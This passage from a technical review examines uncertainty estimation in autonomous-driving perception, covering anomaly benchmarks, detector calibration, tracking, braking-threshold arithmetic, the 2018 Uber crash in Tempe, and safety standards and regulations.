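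This raised average precision on a filtered version of Lost and Found from 73.7%, with ordinary training of the same classifier, to 80.9%. The test used only the ratio between the two outputs, after adding one to each amount of evidence, so it shows that the training helped but doesn't show that the total evidence reliably measures uncertainty.

Training on images with pasted objects can teach a network to look for unfamiliar textures. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) instead moves familiar things, such as bins and traffic cones, from the roadside into the lane, so the network has to learn that a cone can be an obstacle because of where it stands.

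### The road benchmarks

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* that such tests use strange objects because people can label where those objects are, while nobody can label the true uncertainty of a pixel. They pasted objects into street images, which gives exact labels but may reward methods that detect the pasting, so they also included real images from the Lost and Found dataset. Chan, Lis and colleagues used only real images in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and kept the test labels private.

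| Benchmark | Contents | Objects to find |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 112 stereo videos with 2,104 labelled images | 37 kinds of obstacle on the road |
| Fishyscapes | Street images with pasted objects, plus 375 relabelled images from Lost and Found | Anything outside the usual street classes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 images from the web | 26 kinds of unfamiliar object, anywhere in the image |
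| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 images, some with snow or at night | 31 kinds of obstacle on the road |
| CODA | 1,500 driving scenes with 5,937 boxes | 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones |

The next table gives recent results on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Average precision (AP) now measures how well a method ranks pixels instead of boxes, and FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels it flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

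| | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, 2024 | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| Hölle and colleagues, 2025 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 91.1% | 0.2% |
| Mu and colleagues, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| Delić and colleagues, 2026 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

These two small test sets are close to solved by this measure, but a larger benchmark called ISSU is not. When Delić and colleagues trained SAFe on Cityscapes and tested it on the harder part of ISSU, it reached an AP of 85.8% for obstacles on the road but only 28.7% for anomalies anywhere in the scene.

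Comparisons between papers also need care. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, Delić and colleagues report an AP of 40.6% for the PixOOD method, while Mu and colleagues report 93.6%. The two groups may have used different versions of the method or different images.

### What a driver would notice

SAFe's false positive rate of 0.04% means that it wrongly marks about 320 pixels of clear road as obstacles in an average image, the area of a patch 18 pixels square. The images in the obstacle track have 1920 × 1080 pixels, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). On average, about 810,000 of those pixels show clear road and 2,500 show obstacles.

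The effect on a driver depends on how these pixels are spread out. If they all fall in one image out of a hundred, they form a false obstacle 180 pixels square. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, that is as wide as a car 20 metres ahead. At ten images per second, one would appear every ten seconds, and a vehicle that braked for each would be unusable.

The true number of such events could be much lower, because one error may persist through many images of the same place. Software can also ignore objects that appear in only one image, but that doesn't help with a patch of tar that looks like an obstacle in every image.

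Pixel scores also favour large objects. If a test set contains one obstacle of 20,000 pixels and ten of 100 pixels each, a method that finds only the large one still detects 95% of the obstacle pixels. When Delić and colleagues scored whole objects instead, SAFe's AP on the obstacle images was 66.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The imbalance is even greater with lidar. *ReinSeg* (2026) tests on 1,960 scans with 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. An average scan has about 45 anomalous points among 99,000. A false positive rate of 1% would flag about 990 ordinary points per scan, 22 times the number of anomalous points.

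### Detectors that search for words

An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of words as well as an image. It turns the words and the image regions into vectors, and scores each region by how well its vector matches each word's vector. Because the detector learns from large collections of images with text, an engineer can add "mattress" to the list without collecting any driving images of mattresses. Examples include Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWLv2.

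Someone still has to think of the label, and the detector has to locate the object. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) tested adding labels after calibration. On general images, 11% to 30% of objects with added labels had no overlapping box, depending on the detector, compared with about 2% of objects with the original labels.

Tests on driving data are often a poor measure of whether a detector can find objects it has no class for. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) separates naming objects from locating them. The Waymo data in its tests has labels only for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. On nuScenes, it compares its method with others that train on the true boxes without their classes. This is a fair way to study naming, but a vehicle on the road has to locate objects without true boxes.

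Knowledge of language can also help pixel methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method raised AP on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes from 46.0% to 69.5%. The paper attributes its gains on other road datasets mainly to fewer false positives on ordinary background.

### Video language models on dashcam clips

Vision-language models describe a scene in sentences. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 25 models that accept video: GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, 16 open general-purpose models and seven specialized for driving. Their benchmark, DashBench, has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories, including collisions, near misses, loss of control and hazards on the road surface.

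Each model received 16 frames per clip and five prompts. One prompt asked what was unusual, another asked what was dangerous, and a third asked only for a detailed description. A fourth asked whether anything was unusual or dangerous and requested a yes or no with an explanation. The fifth began by defining a corner case. Another language model judged whether each answer described the right event, and its judgments on a sample agreed almost perfectly with people's.

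| | Average of five prompts | Best prompt | Description without a hint | Yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 46.5% | 31.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.4% | 39.6% | 29.8% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B), best open general model | 20.7% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-OV-RS, best driving specialist | 10.0% | 14.9% | 11.6% | – |

The high scores in the last column mean little. Every clip contains an unusual or dangerous event, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The test can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm on an ordinary road.

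Some models described the scene fluently but left out the hazard. Others invented vehicles or manoeuvres, or described a collision as a near miss. In one clip, GPT-5 failed to mention a truck merging dangerously ahead, even when all 16 frames came from that moment. Restricting the frames to the event raised GPT-5's average only from 34.4% to 38.2% on the 823 clips where the event took up less than half the video. Too few relevant frames can therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

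GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Most of the clips also test whether a model understands an event over time. A model that misreads a collision might still easily name a mattress in a single sharp image.

What a model reports also depends on its instructions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that models often omit a hazard when asked about something else, even though they report it when asked for everything important. In written radiology cases, GPT-4o mentioned the hazard 8% of the time when asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, and almost always when asked for all significant findings. The effect was weaker in written driving scenarios, but it is still a reason not to ask a model only about the car ahead if it should also report debris.

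### Is their confidence calibrated for rare objects?

The available measurements give little reason to trust the scores of open-vocabulary detectors. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tested these detectors on farm images, notes that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. The best score threshold ranged from 0.10 for OWLv2 to 0.41 for SAM3. A planner that treated these scores as probabilities would react differently depending on how an engineer worded the prompt.

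Conformal calibration doesn't fully solve this problem. With a target error of 5% for added labels, the method in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* often found no useful threshold. For most of the detectors, it had to fall back on including every label in at least 77% of the trials, largely because so many objects had no matching box.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared general and driving-specific models that answer in words, using clean and corrupted images. No model did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and higher accuracy did not always come with more reliable confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which is not about driving, found that confident wrong answers most often came from the model misperceiving or inventing something in the image.

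These studies cover farm scenes, general images and degraded driving images. They don't measure calibration separately for rare road objects. A planner would need that measurement before relying on a model's 80% confidence that an object is a mattress.

### Do these methods make per-object uncertainty unnecessary?

Occupancy grids may be enough for a large, solid object, since the vehicle has to avoid it whatever its class, and the grid already gives a probability that something is there.

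Harmless objects are harder to handle. A plastic bag can also return lidar pulses, and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan counts every object surrounded by road as an obstacle. Lost and Found includes a group that *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls "random non-hazards". A vehicle using a method that does very well on these benchmarks could therefore still stop for every plastic bag. Before driving over one, the vehicle needs an estimate of how likely the label "plastic bag" is to be wrong.

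A detector needs an uncertainty estimate for small debris for a different reason, which is that the evidence is weak. A lidar with beams 0.2° apart leaves 17 cm gaps between them at 50 metres, so a board 5 cm thick may not reflect a single pulse. Mu and colleagues' method is also weaker on very small obstacles, with an AP of 77.8% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

Vision-language models can lose such objects when images are shrunk before processing. *UniUGP* (2025), a driving model from ByteDance whose training data includes Lost and Found, trains its scene-understanding part on images of 224 × 224 pixels. If a full Lost and Found image is shrunk to that size, a mattress 20 cm thick and 50 metres away is about two pixels high.

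These methods' scores also need calibration. AP and FPR95, like mAP, depend only on the ranking of the scores. FPR95 also uses the test labels to set its threshold, but a vehicle needs a threshold before it encounters the object.

Running time limits which methods a vehicle can use. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, in which time a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 214 metres. SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time, but even without it the vehicle would travel more than 50 metres. Hölle and colleagues add only a small classifier to the features of one large network, and Mu and colleagues add a small branch to an ordinary segmentation network. The stereo method from 2016 needed only 50 milliseconds for its core calculation, in which time the vehicle would travel 1.4 metres.

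## What can a vehicle do with an uncertainty estimate?

Even a fast, well-calibrated estimate makes no difference until other software in the vehicle uses it. In a conventional design, that software works in four steps. Sensor fusion combines measurements from cameras, lidar and radar, and tracking links the detections of each object over time. Prediction then forecasts where the objects will go, and planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

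### Fusion and tracking

Sensor fusion can use the same variance-weighted formula as BayesOD. Suppose a camera places a car 54 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and lidar places it at 50 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The combined estimate is 50.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.97 metres. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. This is more plausible for two different sensors than for ten boxes from one network, although heavy rain can affect both sensors at once.

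Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be by now and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. For a single coordinate with predicted position *x* and variance *P*, and a detection at *z* with variance *R*, the update is

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+K(z-x),\qquad P_{\text{new}}=(1-K)P$$

Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 50 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the detector then places it at 53 metres.

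| Detector's stated standard deviation | *K* | New position | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.8 | 52.4 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 m | 0.5 | 51.5 m | 0.71 m |
| 3 m | 0.1 | 50.3 m | 0.95 m |

The same detection moves the track by 2.4 metres or by 0.3 metres, depending on the error the detector reports. If the detector is 3 metres off but reports an error of 0.5 metres, the track jumps, and the filter may also estimate that a stationary car is moving.

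Many trackers ignore this information. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that they use a fixed *R*, even though the error varies from one detection to the next. *CANMOT* (2026) measured the errors on nuScenes and found that they also differ between object classes.

The variance also affects how the tracker matches detections to objects. In the example, the expected spread of the difference between prediction and detection is √(*P* + *R*). The 3-metre difference is 2.7 times this spread if the detector's estimated error is 0.5 metres, but only 0.95 times if it is 3 metres. A tracker that rejects matches beyond 2.5 times the spread would start a new track in the first case and lose the car's history.

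*UncertaintyTrack* (Lee and Waslander, 2024) replaced the usual *R* with the detector's covariance and made three other changes, including a final round of matching with boxes enlarged by their estimated error. On the BDD100K validation videos, identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one object with another, fell by 19%, from 46,732 to 37,682, but false detections rose from 21,775 to 27,099.

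The gain is small compared with other differences between trackers. On the test videos, the paper's version of the tracker ByteTrack had 73,124 identity switches, compared with 15,466 in the published ByteTrack result. More recently, *CalibTrack* (2026) trained a separate module to predict the covariance of each pedestrian detection, and reports that this can improve calibration and tracking.

### Prediction and safety margins

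Class uncertainty matters for predicting motion because different kinds of objects move differently. If the object ahead might be a mattress or a deer, the vehicle has to allow for both.

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a method that calculates a separate collision probability for each action a road user might take. According to the paper, weighting these probabilities by how likely each action is and adding them up can understate the risk when an unlikely action would probably cause a collision. Suppose an animal at the roadside has a 95% chance of staying there and a 5% chance of crossing, and crossing would lead to a collision 80% of the time. The weighted sum is 4%, so a planner with a limit of 5% would take no precaution.

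A planner can turn box uncertainty into a safety margin. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) draw an ellipse that contains another vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarge it to allow for the size of both vehicles. The planner must keep its own vehicle's centre outside this region. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the 95% ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from its centre. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres therefore adds about 0.5 metres of clearance, while a standard deviation of 1 metre adds nearly 2.5 metres, which may block the next lane.

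They tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded scenes, with three ways of predicting how other vehicles will move. HAICU and Trajectron++ are neural networks with nearly the same design, but only HAICU takes class probabilities as an input. The third method assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. These are the results when the planner looked eight seconds ahead. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures discomfort.

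| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress compared with an expert driver | 68% | 43% | 77% |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Jerk | 0.18 m/s³ | 0.48 m/s³ | 0.17 m/s³ |

The planner drove more smoothly and kept a larger time margin with HAICU than with Trajectron++. But nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use that extra input in the test. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of good predicted distributions than for the value of class uncertainty. The constant-velocity method, which uses a fixed variance and no class information, also came close to HAICU's score.

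Shah and colleagues then multiplied HAICU's variances by different factors. With a quarter of the original variance, progress rose from 60% to 70%, but the time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. With five times the variance, the driving score fell from 0.73 to 0.64, so overstating uncertainty also made the driving worse. The differences in time to collision are not much larger than the noise in the results.

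Planners can also use the collision probability directly. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. The planner either keeps the probability below a limit or minimizes it along with other objectives.

### When to brake for something that may not be there

Suppose a possible obstacle in the vehicle's path is real with probability *p*. Let *F* be the cost of braking needlessly and *C* the cost of a collision. Braking costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and driving on costs *pC*, so the vehicle should brake when

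$$(1-p)F<pC,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+C}$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold for braking is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. This assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If braking prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to about 2%.

With such a low threshold, calibration matters most when the stated probability is low. The vehicle brakes for a detection with a stated probability of 90%, which is the right choice whether the true probability is 70% or 99%. But if detections with a stated probability of 0.5% are real 5% of the time, the vehicle drives on when it should brake. The average loss from driving on is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, compared with 0.95 from braking.

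Detectors usually discard boxes with scores this low. The lower of Hall and colleagues' two score thresholds is 0.05, which is five times the braking threshold. A detector using it would discard a box around a mattress that scored 0.03 for "truck", and the planner would never receive it.

If the vehicle keeps these boxes and brakes for every detection with a calibrated probability of 2%, it will brake needlessly 49 times out of 50. Passengers may not accept that, in which case the ratio of 1 to 99 gives too little weight to needless braking.

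A gentler response is often better. If easing off the accelerator does a tenth as much harm as braking hard and is enough to avoid the collision, its probability threshold is only 0.1%. The vehicle can slow slightly while the obstacle is distant and uncertain, and brake harder if later images raise the probability.

Low probabilities are also difficult to verify. To measure a true frequency of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, engineers need about 2,500 labelled detections with the same score. They can collect that many for ordinary false alarms, but not for each rare kind of debris.

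### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had done. The vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a road with street lights.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
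|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it had no history showing that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also treated objects in the "other" class as stationary and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

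At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The vehicle hit the woman at about 39 mph.

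A tracker that preserved class uncertainty could have kept a single track with probabilities for vehicle, bicycle and other. Each reclassification would then have shifted the probabilities without erasing the object's path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 74 metres away, so a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Such moderate braking would have had little downside if the object had turned out to be harmless.

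However, the software could have kept the object's path without using probabilities. After the crash, Uber changed it to retain an object's earlier positions when the classification changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid hitting her.

Better uncertainty estimates would not have removed the one-second delay. Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With Uber's later limit, which was four times higher, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

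An uncertainty estimate also would not have replaced the other safeguards that failed. The human operator was looking down until about a second before impact, while a television show streamed on a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17.

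### What needless braking costs

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

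The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated unexpected braking in ordinary cars and robotaxis. In February 2022 it opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas, after 354 complaints in nine months. In 2024 it investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to update their software.

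These cases show that *F* in the braking rule includes injuries to people outside the vehicle as well as discomfort for its passengers. *F* also changes from moment to moment. Hard braking is riskier when a motorcycle is close behind, so the threshold should be higher then, and it can be lower on an empty road.

The trade-off can also change when the software improves. Uber removed its one-second delay in stages and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

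### Which uncertainty is worth resolving?

A vehicle can sometimes get more information before it acts, for example by asking a person or a larger model for help. This is most useful when the probability of an object is near the braking threshold. Suppose braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for an object has a loss of 99. At a probability of 1%, which looks like near-certainty that nothing is there, braking and driving on both have an expected loss of 0.99, so a perfect answer would reduce the expected loss by 0.99. At 80%, the vehicle would brake anyway, with an expected loss of 0.2, so the answer could reduce it by only 0.2. At 0.01%, the vehicle would drive on, and the reduction could be only about 0.01.

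In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a vehicle that can query a more capable model over a network. Their software generates several versions of the scene that fit the detector's uncertainty estimates and plans a path through each. It queries the other model only if resolving the uncertainty would probably improve the path enough to justify the query. The vehicle ignores answers that arrive too late. It also enlarges each obstacle according to the estimated uncertainty of its bounding box.

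The system was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a route of about 110 metres. The table shows average finish times for successful runs, by the number of objects of unknown kinds on the route.

| Unknown objects | No outside help | Help at fixed intervals | Help when it should improve the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
| 1 | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |

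The selective method succeeded in close to 100% of its runs in every setting, with failures including collisions and getting stuck. Its success rate was more than 6% higher than that of the next-best method. It was fastest only with two unknown objects, and its speed then varied slightly more than with fixed intervals. In another test, it needed two requests for help instead of four.

Wider margins around objects can leave a vehicle unable to proceed. At a simulated crossroads, the vehicle without outside help failed every time because it left such wide margins around a doghouse and an unfamiliar truck that the planner could not find a way through.

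The remote model had a large advantage because it had been trained on all 49 kinds of object in the dataset, including those unknown to the vehicle's detector. The tests don't show what happens with objects that neither model was trained on. The vehicle's detector also flagged only 61% of the unknown objects in the test images, and a vehicle can't query the remote model about an object it has not flagged.

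Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address missed objects more directly in *Check Your Blind Spots*. They first run a detector on a low-resolution image, then place imaginary objects at many positions around the vehicle and check which ones would change the planner's action. The detector examines only those positions at high resolution, along with the detections that justify the current action. When the vehicle is driving straight ahead, for example, those positions form a corridor in front of it that gets longer with speed.

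On three driving datasets, the method led to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of images, while using about a quarter of the pixels. It doesn't need any sign of an object in the first image, so it can find a small obstacle that was invisible at low resolution. But if the detector has learned to treat mattresses as background, looking more closely may not help.

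### Safe stops, remote assistance and data collection

If uncertainty stays high, a vehicle can move to what regulators call a minimal risk condition. Arizona's 2018 rules describe this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Stopping is not safe everywhere, because a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle, as the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco did.

Remote assistance works best once the vehicle has slowed or stopped, because at 100 km/h it travels 139 metres during a five-second wait for an answer. The human assistant can also be wrong, as in the school bus incident in Austin. A useful request would show the assistant which object the software is unsure about and what the vehicle would do in each case.

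A company can also use uncertainty to decide which of its recorded images are worth labelling. An image of a motorised tricycle that scores 0.4 for "car" and 0.4 for "motorcycle" is a good candidate, and after training on enough labelled examples, the detector may recognize other tricycles. This method would miss a mattress that the detector confidently treats as background, so labellers may never see the images that could improve the detector most.

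Engineers can add other triggers for selecting images, such as hard braking or an object that lidar measures but the detector misses. The CODA dataset came from a search for such missed objects, though most of the search's detections were false alarms. Images chosen because the detector was uncertain are useful for training, but they are not a random sample of driving, so they would distort a recalibration or a conformal guarantee.

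### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some of these models, such as UniAD, still detect and track objects as an intermediate step. Others produce no list of objects, so they have no bounding boxes whose error they could estimate and no class probabilities to calibrate.

Engineers can still estimate the uncertainty of the path, but this is not the same as the risk of a crash. If one planned path passes a mattress on the left and another passes it on the right, the paths differ greatly, yet both may be safe. Conversely, several networks that all fail to detect the mattress can produce similar paths straight over it.

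*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision. Its inputs are UniAD's internal features and the predicted paths of other road users. When the predicted risk is high, the vehicle brakes to a stop. The paper tests this in a simulator that recreates real streets and adds dangerous situations, and compares it with a simple rule based on overlap between the planned path and UniAD's own predictions.

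| Collisions in simulation | UniAD | With the overlap rule | With the risk network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The risk network cut collisions by almost two thirds, but the simple rule achieved much of the improvement. In the simulator, uncertainty from dropout identified dangerous plans no better than guessing.

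The test could not measure any loss of comfort, because every situation was dangerous. On ordinary recorded driving, false alarms were a serious problem. At one false alarm every two minutes, the risk network detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a planned path would have led to a collision, depending on the driving model. To detect 71% to 84%, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds.

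Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recorded data involved an object that the driving model had not detected. A simpler version of the risk network, which uses only internal features, still ranked most of these cases as riskier than normal driving. But when Xiong and colleagues limited false alarms to 10% of safe cases, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of collisions with detected objects. The internal features therefore contain some information about missed objects, but not enough to rely on.

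### What standards and regulations ask

Two safety standards deal with hazards that nobody has anticipated. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the danger from a system that works as designed but is inadequately designed. A typical case is a detector that misses a mattress even though its hardware and code have no faults. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

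UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Developers must consider gaps in what the vehicle can perceive, and they must monitor the vehicle in use for signs that their assumptions were wrong. Encountering unknown objects more often than expected would be one such sign.

Neither standard requires a probability or an error estimate for each object. A developer can use such estimates as evidence, but then has to show that they are reliable in the conditions where the vehicle will drive.

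When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, American regulators had set no performance standard for automated driving, and companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment. The NTSB recommended making these assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them. Its recommendations covered managing risk during testing, such as by monitoring the human operators, and did not mention uncertainty estimates.

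The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific about debris. They require a vehicle to detect the risk of colliding with an obstacle that appears suddenly, including a lost load, and to brake or steer to avoid a reasonably foreseeable collision. They don't prescribe a method, so a lidar system that brakes for any large solid object in the lane might meet the requirement for a mattress.
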